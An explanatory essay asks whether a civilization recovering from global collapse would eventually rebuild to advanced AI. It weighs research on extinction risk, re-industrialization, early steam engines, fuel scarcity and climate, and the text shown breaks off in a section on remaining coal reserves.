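# Whether a civilization recovering from collapse would rebuild to advanced AI

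## What collapse, recovery and rebuilding to advanced AI mean

A civilizational collapse is a large, lasting, worldwide loss of population, industry and organization that leaves some people alive. A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an asteroid strike might cause one. Researchers who study such catastrophes have mostly asked whether the survivors would die out and, if not, whether their descendants would regain an industrial economy. A further question is whether those descendants would eventually build advanced AI, either for the first time or again. Advanced AI here means systems at or beyond the 2026 frontier that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Such systems need chip factories, data centres and a great deal of electricity, and a collapse could take all of these away.

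If a collapse only delays advanced AI, people in the year 2500 or 5000 will face much the same decisions about it that people face now. If a collapse prevents advanced AI permanently, humans will never experience whatever good or harm it would have done. Supporting the claim of a delay requires finding only one workable route back, however slow, while supporting the claim of "never" requires showing that every route stays closed for as long as humans last.

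A permanent barrier, meaning an obstacle that no amount of waiting removes, would prevent a recovering civilization from ever reaching advanced AI. So would a refusal to build it that never lapsed. Even without a barrier, the civilization could fail because of a competing hazard, an event such as extinction or a second collapse that strikes before it finishes rebuilding. If, to use invented numbers, the rebuilders had a 5% chance of reaching advanced AI and a 1% chance of dying out in each century, they would reach advanced AI first in five cases out of six and die out first in the other. Without the hazard, the chance that they still hadn't reached it after sixty centuries would be below 5%.

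### How far a society falls

The deeper a collapse, the more the survivors' descendants have to redo. In the shallowest kind, states and long-distance trade fail while farms and workshops keep working. A video script by the channel A Happier World, which summarizes a chapter of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, gives the example of the Bronze Age collapse. Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite civilization fell, and Egypt and Assyria weakened. That collapse was regional, but a worldwide one today might not stay shallow for long, because most industries depend on goods and services from other countries.

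A Happier World uses "collapse" for a deeper loss, in which society can no longer create most industrial and postindustrial technology. People can still farm, but nobody can make a tractor. In the deepest kind of collapse, people lose farming too. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)* (Ord and MacAskill, 2018), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a return to a pre-agricultural state "or something like that" as an example of unrecoverable collapse.

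Authors define collapse in ways that don't match these depths. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where much of this literature appears, counts any drastic worldwide fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, that lasts for an extended period. This covers all the cases above. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez requires more severe damage, but for a much shorter time. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), she defines collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems (industrial agriculture, water, power, transport, telecommunications, effective government) producing little or nothing for more than six months. A world that got its power stations running again in the second year would still have collapsed by her definition. The meaning of a claim that humanity would probably recover from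 "collapse" therefore depends on which definition the author uses.

### Collapse and extinction

None of these levels of collapse amounts to extinction, but some writers have argued that collapse would lead to it because the survivors could not feed themselves or would become too few to sustain a population. Rodriguez tested this claim by asking whether humanity would die out within about a generation after each of three hypothetical catastrophes.

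In her mildest case, half the world's people die without major damage to infrastructure or climate, and she judges extinction "exceedingly unlikely". With 90% dead, heavy damage and something like a nuclear winter (soot from burning cities that blocks sunlight for years), she calls extinction "very unlikely". Even with 99.99% dead, which leaves about 800,000 people, she rates it "fairly unlikely". Her best guess is that the number of survivors would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than not.

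Part of her reasoning is that food stocks and leftover goods would keep some survivors alive while they learned to farm or fish, and that between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. She acknowledges that well-equipped European expeditions starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers lacked local knowledge. But many survivors of a global catastrophe would be local people who have that knowledge.

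Survivors would live in scattered groups, and humanity would go extinct only if every group died out. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds, it rises to 45%, but Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that a group of that size would face such odds. She acknowledges that a shared cause, such as harvests failing everywhere at once, would make extinction more likely than this calculation suggests.

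She calls the study a first step, and parts of it rest on popular books and conversations with experts. It covers only the first generation or so after a collapse, so it leaves out a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation that end in extinction. This gap matters for the question of advanced AI because a slow rebuilding would expose people to such hazards for far longer than one generation. Still, extinction soon after a collapse looks like the least likely outcome, unless the catastrophe itself kills nearly everyone.

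### Unrecoverable collapse

After a collapse, people could survive indefinitely and still never rebuild civilization. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, treats this outcome as a distinct kind of existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He classifies these catastrophes by the future they lock humanity into. Extinction leaves a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilization, and unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilization in a terrible form, with little or no value.

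Unrecoverable collapse in this sense would rule out advanced AI, but a civilization could also recover and never build it. For example, a world with farms, printing presses and hydroelectric dams could last for a hundred thousand years without its engineers ever managing to make a modern chip. It would never have advanced AI, yet it would be odd to call it a world without civilization. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a forum essay, sets a much higher bar for recovery. Its definition covers any world where population, science, technology and industry never return to their earlier levels, which would include this one. The choice of definition matters because someone can consistently think that unrecoverable collapse in Ord's sense is very improbable and that a collapse would probably mean no advanced AI.

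### A long collapse and a permanent one

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis of AI risk, distinguishes a long collapse from an unrecoverable one. A society's capacities may stay reduced for generations or centuries while recovery remains possible. The collapse is irreversible only if the conditions needed to restore those capacities are permanently gone. According to the paper, showing this takes evidence about why restoration would stay out of reach. Neither a failure to recover by a particular date nor a low estimated chance of recovery is enough.

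A long delay does little by itself to show that a civilization will never recover. According to A Happier World, Rome passed its ancient peak population only in the 1930s, some 1,400 years after its decline. An observer in the year 1000 could have taken about five centuries without recovery as evidence that Rome would never be so large again, and would have been wrong. Rome is a weak guide to the prospects of a whole planet, however, because it was one city in a wider world that kept developing.

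Forecasts tend to blur the distinction between building advanced AI late and never building it, because a forecasting question usually has a closing date. For example, the answer to "If civilization collapses in 2060, will anyone have built advanced AI by 2300?" is "no" whether advanced AI is first built in 2350 or never. A forecaster could therefore give the question a probability of 5% and still be certain that civilization will eventually rebuild to advanced AI.

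One way around this is to ask for probabilities by several dates, since the chance of "never" can't be estimated from a single early date. If a forecaster gives 20% by 2300, 60% by 3000, 75% by 5000 and 76% by 20,000 (again invented numbers), the probability has nearly stopped rising, and the remaining 24% is roughly the forecaster's probability of "never".

### From recovery to advanced AI

"Recovery" has no standard definition either, and most authors set the bar well short of AI. A Happier World, following MacAskill's chapter, asks whether survivors would re-industrialize, that is, make a second transition from farming and crafts to powered machinery and mass production. Other writers put the bar at the point where a society again has weapons that could bring down civilization, which means roughly the technology of 1945. Sienicki and Sienicki want enough capacity for a viable human future,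 and say explicitly that recovery need not recreate present technologies. A civilization could meet any of these standards without a single transistor. (Nobody had built one in 1945.)

An optimistic estimate of recovery is therefore an estimate of only part of the journey. The whole of it can be set out as four steps. The survivors and their descendants must stay alive and farm (S). They must re-industrialize (I). They must learn to make advanced chips in quantity (C), and then they must choose to build advanced AI (B). The probability that all four happen is

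P(advanced AI) = P(S) × P(I | S) × P(C | S, I) × P(B | S, I, C)

where the vertical bar means "given". P(I | S), for example, is the chance of re-industrializing given that people have survived and farmed.

The steps in this formula depend on one another. For example, a world with enough cheap energy to industrialize also has a better chance of running a chip factory. The conditional probabilities account for this, provided that each one is estimated as if the earlier steps have already succeeded. Otherwise it is easy to count the same obstacle twice, once as a reason why industry might not return and again as a reason why chips might not.

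The other common mistake is to take each number from a different author. In discussing their own probabilities, Sienicki and Sienicki warn that estimates cannot be combined directly if they start from different events or use different time horizons or endpoints. So a survival estimate for a catastrophe that kills half the world's people should not be multiplied by a re-industrialization estimate for one that kills 99%.

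Here is an illustrative example. The numbers are not anybody's estimates, and they refer to one fixed collapse with no closing date.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survive and farm | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Re-industrialize | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Make advanced chips | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Choose to build | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Someone with these views is confident about every step and would probably say that civilization would recover, but their estimates imply about a 24% chance that advanced AI never arrives. About 18 of those 24 percentage points come from the last two steps, which studies of recovery usually leave out. To be 95% sure of advanced AI with four equally likely steps, one would need to put each at nearly 99%.

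The result depends heavily on the weakest step. If the chance of making advanced chips is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the product drops to 0.42 and "never" becomes the more likely outcome, even if the evidence that people would survive and industrialize is strong.

The last step differs from the others because it depends on what people want. Haydn Belfield, in a comment on the script by A Happier World, summarized his book chapter on collapse by saying that extinction through collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, though he could not rule them out. He thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems might dominate a recovered world. Those systems would affect whether anyone builds advanced AI. A refusal to build it that lasted three centuries and then ended would count only as a delay, so the 0.90 in the table has to account for the chance that any later generation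 changes its mind.

All four probabilities may also depend on whether the collapse comes before or after someone has built advanced AI. If it comes before, rebuilders would have to discover for themselves that such systems are possible. If it comes after, they could know this from the start and might inherit models and chips, but they might also have reason to fear the technology, especially if it caused the collapse.

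## The case that collapse is only a delay

MacAskill, Ord, Belfield and Rodriguez all think humanity would probably recover from collapse. Rodriguez gives the most detailed reasoning, in a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published more than two years later. She imagines a collapse in which people lose farming as well as industry and live by hunting and gathering. If their descendants could still rebuild, a society that had kept its farms should find it easier.

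### Farming and industry a second time

Rodriguez thinks that if history ran again from the start, people would very likely develop farming again. People in several isolated regions began to farm independently, within about 5,000 years of one another. The leading explanation is that domesticating plants takes a stable, mild climate, which humans had only after the last glacial period ended around 11,700 years ago. If that is right, farming did not depend on a rare insight, and people who had lost it would take it up again once the climate allowed.

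She expects this to happen within years, which seems too quick for anyone starting with wild plants. According to Jehn's (2024) review of research on collapse and recovery, farming in the Near East took around 2,000 years to develop from early attempts into an established practice. But an extra 2,000 years would still be a delay.

Industry is a harder case than farming because it has arisen only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Rodriguez argues that this does not show the conditions for it are extremely rare, because there would have been only one industrial revolution even if they were common. By the eighteenth century goods and ideas travelled between continents, so other countries copied British methods before they had time to develop their own. Farming could begin several times because the places where it began had little or no contact with one another.

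The Americas before European contact were the closest thing to an independent test of whether societies industrialize. MacAskill acknowledges in What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* that in 1500, after thousands of years of farming, their peoples were not close to industrial technology. Nobody knows whether or when they would have industrialized without colonization. Their lack of industry by 1500 is only weak evidence against the optimists, since farmers in Europe and Asia also went thousands of years without industry.

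Some economic historians think other societies came close to industrializing. Between the first century BC and the first century AD, the Roman Empire had a fast-growing population, rising coal production, extensive trade, property rights and growing demand for consumer goods. Eric Jones, one of the economic historians Rodriguez cites, sees the beginnings of an industrial revolution in China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127). China then had printing with type, blast furnaces, water-powered textile machinery and ships that carried 200 to 600 tons of freight. It made far more cast iron than before, and its farm output grew faster than its population, even though the number of registered households nearly tripled between 980 and 1101. Rodriguez writes that this growth stalled in the mid-thirteenth century with the fall of the Song.

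If bad luck cut these episodes short, an industrial revolution could easily have come one or two thousand years earlier than it did. But Rome and China were both rich, commercial societies that got this far and then stopped, which could also mean that the preconditions are common and the last step is hard. Historians also identify near misses by looking for features that Britain later had, which may exaggerate how close Rome and China came.

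Academics disagree about what Britain had that the others lacked. Some think that a growing population with money to spend was enough, in which case Rome and Song China were unlucky. Others think that plentiful natural resources were critical, so only extractive societies such as the Roman and European colonial empires had a real chance. A third view is that Britain had a much rarer combination of conditions, including institutions and a culture that rewarded innovation. In one version, coal was cheap and wages were high, so it paid to build machines that burned coal and saved labour. Britain also had wealth from its colonies, well-educated inventors and a growing commitment to the scientific method. Another scholar, Frey, emphasizes politics, arguing that the British government backed capitalists against the workers their machines displaced, while the French government backed the workers.

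To be cautious, Rodriguez assumes that the combination was rare. She still thinks it would recur, and her best guess is that the right conditions arise once every 10,000 years. That estimate is based on a single case, so it could be far too high or far too low.

The rarity of Britain's circumstances matters most if survivors have to invent industry from nothing. Countries that industrialized later didn't have to, because they could copy methods that already worked. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft suggests that developing countries that caught up by copying are a better guide to recovery than a rerun of history. But those countries could hire foreign engineers and import working machines, while survivors would have to learn from wreckage and books.

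### What survivors would inherit

Survivors would have a head start over their ancestors in several ways:

| What survivors inherit | What their ancestors had to do |
| --- | --- |
| Domesticated crops, from fields or seed vaults | Breed them from wild plants, over many generations |
| Scrap iron, steel and other refined metal | Find ore and build furnaces to smelt it |
| Precision screws, which can be used to cut more screws | Spend 200 to 300 years improving the first precise metal thread |
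| Engines, generators and radios to take apart | Invent them without knowing that they would work |
| Germ theory and cheap remedies, such as sugar and salt in clean water for dehydration | Live with high death rates from infection |
| The scientific method | Develop it over centuries |

Wartime improvisation shows some of what people can build from scavenged parts. Rodriguez describes civilians in the Bosnian War who built floating generators from car alternators, and prisoners of war who made radios with a rusty razor blade in place of a mineral crystal. But these people had grown up with electricity and radio, and their great-grandchildren would have a harder time if nobody had used either for a century.

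Even then they could know that such devices had once existed. Another commenter on Rodriguez's draft argues that inventing new technologies was the slow part of the original history, and that ancient governments preferred to spend their money on monuments. A ruler who knew that research could lead to cannons in fifty years and bombers in a hundred would have a strong reason to pay for it. MacAskill concludes more modestly in What We Owe The Future that knowledge of industrial processes would very likely survive, so a society trying to re-industrialize would probably face fewer barriers than one industrializing for the first time.

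Rodriguez has tried to estimate how much faster the second attempt would go. She guesses that surviving knowledge would multiply the pace by 1.1 to 2, and a healthier, faster-growing population by 1.1 to 3. Leftover goods would help and scarcer natural resources would hinder, and she puts their combined multiplier at 0.5 to 1.5. Her largest multiplier, 5 to 10, is for institutions and values such as property rights, honest government and respect for the scientific method. She argues that these tend to outlast tools and buildings, but calls this part of her estimate "very speculative".

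With a small allowance for hostility to technology (0.9 to 1), all her multipliers together imply a recovery about 3 to 90 times faster than the original history. Without the multiplier for institutions, the range falls to between half and nine times the original pace. So by her own numbers, survivors with books and scrap metal but without the institutions could take longer than their ancestors did.

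The number of survivors matters too. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC. In What We Owe The Future, MacAskill uses this comparison to show that a low population doesn't by itself imply collapse. He also reports Matthew van der Merwe's objection that starting with a low population may be very different from being reduced to one by a catastrophe. MacAskill illustrates this with his own weight. At six he weighed twenty kilograms and was in no danger, but he would surely die if he dropped to that weight now.

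Populations can grow back quickly. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris, in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), that at the record growth rate of the 1960s, about 2.2% a year, humanity could recover from a 90% loss in about a century. At the slower rate she associates with farming societies, recovery would take about 240 years, which still requires growth of nearly 1% a year. *What We Owe The Future* puts average growth between 10,000 BC and AD 1700 at 0.04% a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes almost 5,800 years. Farmers with plenty of empty land and some knowledge of hygiene could probably grow their numbers much faster than the historical average. If they lost that knowledge or ran short of good land, recovery could take millennia instead of centuries.

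MacAskill also looks at how societies have coped with past disasters. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans. According to A Happier World's summary of his chapter, it did little harm to Europe's technological and economic development, and the population had recovered two centuries later. Some economic historians even think the plague sped up growth, because land became plentiful and wages more than doubled. However, Gregory Clark, in a paper that Rodriguez cites, finds that the gains disappeared within a century. Hiroshima had limited train services within days of the atomic bombing and regained its earlier population within a decade. But the rest of Japan could help Hiroshima, and plague survivors kept their farms, towns and trades. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no intact region to send help.

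### No deadline

Rebuilders could also take a long time. MacAskill assumes in What We Owe The Future that Earth will remain habitable for humans for perhaps another 500 million years. An economy growing at only 0.1% a year would be about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 years, a tiny fraction of that period. A natural disaster would probably not wipe out the rebuilders before they finished. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez reasons that natural extinction must be unlikely in any given century, because humans have already survived for between 100,000 and a million years.

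This argument works only if growth accumulates. In most farming societies before the industrial revolution it hardly did, because extra food led to a larger population that was about as poor as before. Rodriguez describes a related trap, in which people who barely grow enough to eat can't risk trying new methods. She expects survivors to escape it by using inherited knowledge. A commenter on her draft is less sure and points out that expensive fuel and minerals might keep economic growth below population growth. If that lasted, waiting longer wouldn't help.

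The record of natural survival also leaves out disasters that people cause. In What We Owe The Future, MacAskill imagines someone who is unsure how fragile civilization is at its current level of technology. They think there is a 90% probability that the chance of collapse in the next century is 1%, and a 10% probability that it is 40%. A collapse would raise their probability for the higher estimate from 10% to 82%. If civilization then returned to its current level, they should expect about a 33% chance of another collapse within a century, compared with 5% before the first one. MacAskill notes that more realistic assumptions would produce a smaller change. But the danger would be greatest when the rebuilders had regained modern technology, which is also when they would be closest to building advanced AI. Rodriguez thinks there might be enough natural resources for one recovery or even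 a few, but is much less sure there would be enough for many.

A shrinking population could create another deadline. *Population After a Catastrophe* predicts that world population would probably not return to its present level after a near-existential catastrophe, because preferences for small families would largely endure. The population would then peak lower, leaving less time to find a way to stop a terminal decline. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft thinks such declines correct themselves, since the descendants of people who have the most children make up a growing share of later generations. That seems plausible over thousands of years, though it depends on children keeping their parents' preference for large families.

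### How confident the optimists are

One reader of *What We Owe the Future* recalls that MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at about 95% if survivors have coal and 90% if they don't. On those figures, losing the coal doubles the chance of failure but leaves recovery very likely. Ord also thinks recovery is likely. In *The Precipice*, he points out that isolated peoples have independently founded civilizations several times. He argues that doing it again would probably be easier, because survivors could take metal from ruined cities and would know that civilization is possible. Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, also thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely.

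Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent investigations would be. Rodriguez thanks MacAskill for his guidance and says she drew heavily on conversations with Belfield and Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization from scratch. MacAskill, in turn, cites Dartnell, Belfield and Ord. A shared mistaken assumption about, say, how much people can learn from books would affect all their conclusions.

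When Rodriguez published her draft, she labelled it outdated, warned that parts of it were probably "substantially wrong", and said she now thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, though she didn't give a new probability. Her main reason was extreme climate change, which could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures might not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years, so survivors could be stuck for millennia.

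MacAskill is less worried about the climate. In a passage from his chapter that appears in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he finds it hard to see how even severe warming could lead directly to collapse, since richer countries would adapt and farmland would open up at higher latitudes. This doesn't fully answer Rodriguez, because after a collapse there might be no rich countries left to adapt. A stronger reply, from *What We Owe The Future*, is that even with fifteen degrees of warming, temperatures in North America, Europe and China would stay below the level that kills the major food crops. If that is right, people could still farm somewhere, although they might have to move a long way.

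### Two assumptions

The optimists' case can hold even if rebuilding would be very difficult, because even a small chance of success in each century adds up over 100,000 years. But they assume that no barrier is permanent, and a single permanent barrier would defeat their case.

The case for a delay also assumes that a society which regains industry will go on to build advanced AI. History offers some support, since Britain's industrial revolution began only about 250 years before the AI systems of 2026. But that is again a single case, and it happened in a connected world economy that grew to billions of people. Much of the evidence for recovery also concerns farming, metalwork and engines. A mechanic can see how a scrapped engine works by taking it apart, but the working parts of an advanced chip are too small to see.

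## The case that industry can be built only once

The oldest proposed example of a permanent barrier is the exhaustion of fuel and ore. In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), the astronomer Fred Hoyle rejected the suggestion that some other species would take over if humans failed. He argued that humans had used up the coal, oil and high-grade metal ores, or soon would, and that without them no species, however competent, could climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology. He thought intelligent life gets "one chance, and one chance only" in each planetary system.

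Hoyle had in mind a new species starting from nothing. Human survivors would have a head start, so his claim doesn't automatically apply to them. In "Out of the ashes", an April 2015 essay for *Aeon*, Lewis Dartnell asked whether a human society starting over without fossil fuels could have its own industrial revolution or would get stuck at the level of the eighteenth century (quoted in No Tech Magazine's *Can We Reboot Civilisation Without Fossil Fuels?*, 2015). His answer was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult" (quoted by Long Now).

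A more recent forum essay on irrecoverable collapse argues that industry couldn't develop the same way again, because people have used up the accessible fossil fuels. But it leaves open whether charcoal could replace coal. Of the three writers, only Hoyle claims that a second industrial revolution is impossible.

### What the argument has to assume

Getting from scarce resources to "never" takes five premises:

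| Premise | If it is false | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry can start only with cheap, concentrated fuel and metal | Rebuilders could start with poorer or more expensive materials | How the first industrial revolution worked |
| People have used up the deposits that are easy to reach | Rebuilders could repeat the original path | How much coal, oil and ore remains near the surface |
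| Reaching the rest takes the industry that the collapse destroyed | Rebuilders could dig it out with simple tools | The depth and quality of the remaining deposits |
| No substitute would work at the start | Rebuilders could use charcoal, water power or scrap | What forests, rivers and ruins can supply |
| Waiting does not help | The obstacle is a delay | Whether knowledge and tools keep improving in a society without industry |

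The conclusion depends on all five premises. Even if the easy coal is gone and the rest lies too deep, industry can return if charcoal is good enough for the first furnaces. If nothing works for 5,000 years and then somebody builds a good water turbine, the shortage only delayed industry. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion has only a 59% chance. At 70% each, the chance is 17%.

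Hoyle treated fuel and metal together, but coal is destroyed when it is burned, while iron remains after it is smelted. In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Dartnell said that even badly corroded metal in ruins would serve as rich ore. The case for a single chance therefore depends mainly on energy, though Dartnell also said that a lot of coal remains close to the surface in places like China and Russia.

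### From wasteful engines to efficient ones

In his essay, Dartnell argues that cheap fuel might matter most when a society first industrializes. In a passage that the blog post *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016) reprints, he asks whether people without readily mined coal would ever get to test "profligate prototypes" of steam engines. Engines efficient enough to run on expensive fuel come from years of improving wasteful ones, which people will keep running only where fuel costs almost nothing. He also doubts that a society could learn to make internal combustion engines without first practising on steam engines, which are much simpler.

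Britain's history fits this argument well. In *Collections*, the historian Bret Devereaux (2022) traces how each stage depended on the one before. By the year 1000, farmers had cleared most of England's forests, leaving trees on only about 15% of the land. In the sixteenth century, as wood became scarce, people began heating their homes and cooking with coal. Miners used up the surface seams and dug deeper mines, which filled with water. By the late 1600s, mine owners badly needed better pumps.

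Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 met this need. Low-pressure steam filled a cylinder while a weight pulled the piston up. A spray of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, which worked the pump. The cold water also chilled the cylinder, so the engine wasted much of its heat. According to *The Steam Engine* (2018), early versions burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, an efficiency of roughly 0.5 percent. They could be used only at coal mines, where they burned pieces too small to sell.

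The engines' operators gradually cut this to 30 pounds. James Watt's engine of 1776 condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot, and he later adapted it to turn machinery smoothly. But according to *The Steam Revolution* (2021), engines did little except pump water until the 1780s. When they helped drive machinery, they usually lifted water that then ran down over a waterwheel.

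Textile making was the next big use for steam engines. Spinning took at least 80% of the labour of turning fibre into cloth. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of 1765 let one person spin several threads at once, limited mainly by the strength of the arm that turned the crank. Factory owners used water power first, but good sites for watermills were limited. Steam engines could supply as much steady power as the owners wanted. The engines needed decades of further improvement before they could carry their own fuel on a train or a ship.

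The economic historian Robert Allen reports in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* that coal use eventually fell to 2 pounds per horsepower-hour. At 45 pounds, a ten-horsepower engine running day and night would burn about 1,800 tonnes of coal a year. Replacing that coal with wood would take 180 to 360 hectares of managed woodland, on Dartnell's figures. At 2 pounds, an engine of the same power would need only 8 to 16 hectares. Rebuilders could easily run the efficient engine on wood, but they would struggle to fuel the wasteful ones that led to it.

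Allen thinks this happened in Britain because developing such an engine was profitable only there. Scientists on the continent did much of the work on air pressure and vacuums that made the steam engine possible, but British coal mines needed draining and could supply almost free fuel. In a lecture, Allen (2010) compares energy prices in six cities in the early 1700s. Energy was cheapest in Newcastle, next to the coalfields, and most expensive in Beijing, though Paris was almost as expensive.

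The spread of Newcomen's engine supports him. *what if they gave an industrial revolution and nobody came* quotes Allen as writing that most of the engines were in Britain, followed by Belgium and France, because that was where the coal mines were. People elsewhere knew about the engine and could have bought parts and hired English mechanics, but few did. This is a problem for optimists who expect inherited knowledge to speed up recovery, because it shows that people can know about a machine and have no reason to use it.

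### Other ways to start

Some engines did run far from coal mines. The Hopkin Thomas Project reproduces an old, approximate count of about 130 engines of the pre-Watt type in 1775. Only 70 were at coal mines, while 30 were in Cornwall, which had metal mines but no coal, and 10 were at London waterworks. The engines away from coal mines were expensive to run, but their owners evidently thought they were worth the cost. By then, however, others had spent decades improving the engines at coal mines. Later engines could therefore pay without nearly free fuel, but this doesn't show that anyone would have developed the first ones without it.

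A bigger weakness in Dartnell's argument is that survivors might already know what a good engine looks like, which the original inventors didn't. Survivors with a description of Watt's condenser wouldn't need to spend sixty years improving Newcomen's design. Dartnell anticipates this point. Long Now quotes him asking whether knowledge of how to build efficient engines would survive a collapse and, if it didn't, what chance people would have of rediscovering it. The argument is therefore much stronger for a society that has lost its technical books, or can no longer use them, than for one that still has engineers.

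But a description might not be enough. Devereaux thinks Romans with the plans for a Newcomen engine couldn't have built one without developing new technology or casting every part in bronze. Europeans could do it because they had spent three centuries learning to make strong cylinders for cannon. The Romans would also have had no profitable use for the engine. Survivors would be better off than the Romans because they could salvage steel pipes and cylinders, but they would still need a use that justified the fuel.

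They might also do without steam engines. *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015) quotes Dartnell's suggestion that a society could connect generators to windmills and waterwheels, then move on to hydroelectric dams and electric trains. Electric motors would do the work of engines, but people would still need heat to make iron, steel, brick, cement and glass. Dartnell doubts that mirrors could easily concentrate enough sunlight for a blast furnace, so he expects people would have to burn wood. He thinks their best chance would be in places like Scandinavia or Canada, with fast rivers and large forests.

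Historians also disagree about how much the first industrial revolution owed to steam. *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* presents the view that England turned to coal because its industries needed heat, and that the industrial revolution was well under way before steam engines mattered much. Crawford (2022) considers Allen's argument that steam power required cheap coal one of the most convincing, but finds explanations based on coal and steam too narrow. If both sources are right, a society could mechanize much of its work without efficient steam engines, but it would still need fuel for its furnaces.

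Wood could supply some of this heat, but not as much as coal did. Economics Observatory's *what can we learn from the role of coal* cites Wrigley's estimate that if woodland had covered half of Britain and all of it had been used to make charcoal for iron, the country could have produced at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year. That would limit the size of an industrial economy, but even a small one could make a few good turbines.

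Devereaux says he has seen no plausible alternative route to industry that doesn't just move the same technologies somewhere else, although he accepts one might exist. His doubt deserves some weight, but we can't tell from a single industrial revolution which of its features were necessary.

The premise that waiting doesn't help looks like the weakest of the five. Allen's reasoning partly supports it, since people who can't profit from a better engine might go without one for a very long time. But people also develop technology for reasons other than profit. European rulers paid for better cannon because they wanted to win wars, and scientists worked out the physics of the vacuum before any steam engine made money. The barrier would be permanent only if every society, for as long as humans last, failed to turn such knowledge into a working industry.

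### Long-lasting climate change

Rodriguez's later worry about extreme warming would apply even if rebuilders had plenty of fuel. If harvests became less reliable than they have been since farming began, more people would have to work the land. Rodriguez estimates that survivors who ran their farms well could match the British agricultural revolution, with one farm worker supporting five other people. If a farm worker could support only one other person, society would have far fewer miners, smiths and teachers.

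Some of the warming would last as long as she fears. The oceans absorb most of the extra carbon dioxide within roughly a thousand years, and rocks take tens to hundreds of thousands of years to remove the rest. But farmers would only need a climate that is mild enough somewhere and steady enough for them to learn which crops grow well, not a full return to today's temperatures. A warmer climate that changed slowly could meet both conditions, and survivors would already have domesticated crops. The worst time for farming might be the first few centuries, while the climate was still changing quickly.

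Warming would permanently prevent industry from returning only if it made farming too poor to support industry in every region. MacAskill's point that crops would survive even extreme warming suggests this is unlikely. But a crop that survives the heat can still fail in a drought, and a region could feed its farmers without producing enough surplus for industry.

Extreme warming has also become less likely. Grist, an environmental magazine, reports that the worst-case scenario for emissions now looks unlikely because countries have adopted clean energy faster. But it also reports that the world appears to have passed 1.5 degrees of warming, with more severe effects than many scientists expected. A collapse would stop most emissions.

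Rebuilders would face both the worst warming and the worst fuel shortages only if people had burned most of the accessible coal before the collapse. Any coal left in the ground would be available to rebuilders and would not have warmed the planet. Lasting warming seems more likely to slow recovery than to prevent it.

### Why a modern collapse might be worse

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that past collapses are a poor guide to a modern one. In Grist's summary, rulers take more and more wealth and power until inequality makes a society so fragile that disease, invasion or a change in climate can bring it down. Past societies usually fell over decades or centuries, and ordinary people sometimes did well afterwards. Kemp writes that a peasant in Spain might barely have noticed the fall of Rome. Archaeologists have found that people in the Mediterranean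 grew taller after Rome fell and had fewer bone lesions and cavities.

He thinks the dangers are much greater today. The world has around 10,000 stockpiled nuclear warheads and faces rapid warming, inequality and fast technological change. People depend on one another more than they did in Roman times. A peasant could keep farming when the empire stopped collecting taxes, but most people in a modern city couldn't feed themselves if deliveries stopped.

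Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, is less alarmed about the present. He told Grist there is little evidence that a collapse is under way, if collapse means a massive and abrupt fall in population. Such falls are rare, and his clearest examples are the Black Death and the destruction of Indigenous societies in the Americas after European conquest. He sees no sign that climate change is about to cause another. Degroot wasn't responding to Kemp's book, and both could be right, since a collapse that is unlikely soon could still be terrible when it came.

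The conquest of the Americas is no better a guide than the Black Death to whether survivors could rebuild alone, because the conquerors took over much of the land.

If a modern collapse would be as severe as Kemp argues, it might kill many of the people who know how to build efficient engines, and Dartnell's argument would matter more. But it wouldn't change how much coal is left in the ground, which determines whether rebuilders would need a substitute for coal.

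## Whether enough accessible fuel is left

More than a trillion tonnes of coal remain in deposits that companies could mine with today's equipment, so Hoyle was wrong to claim that humans had used up their coal or soon would. Survivors wouldn't have that equipment, though, so the size of the reserves doesn't show whether they could reach any of the coal. They might also manage without it by using wood, wind and water for energy.

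### What remains in the ground

The Energy Institute (2024), a professional body for people who work in energy, lists coal reserves that add up to about 1,074 billion tonnes. *How much coal is left*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives a similar world total of 1,161 billion short tons (1,053 billion tonnes) at the end of 2021, with about three-quarters in the United States, Russia, Australia, China and India.

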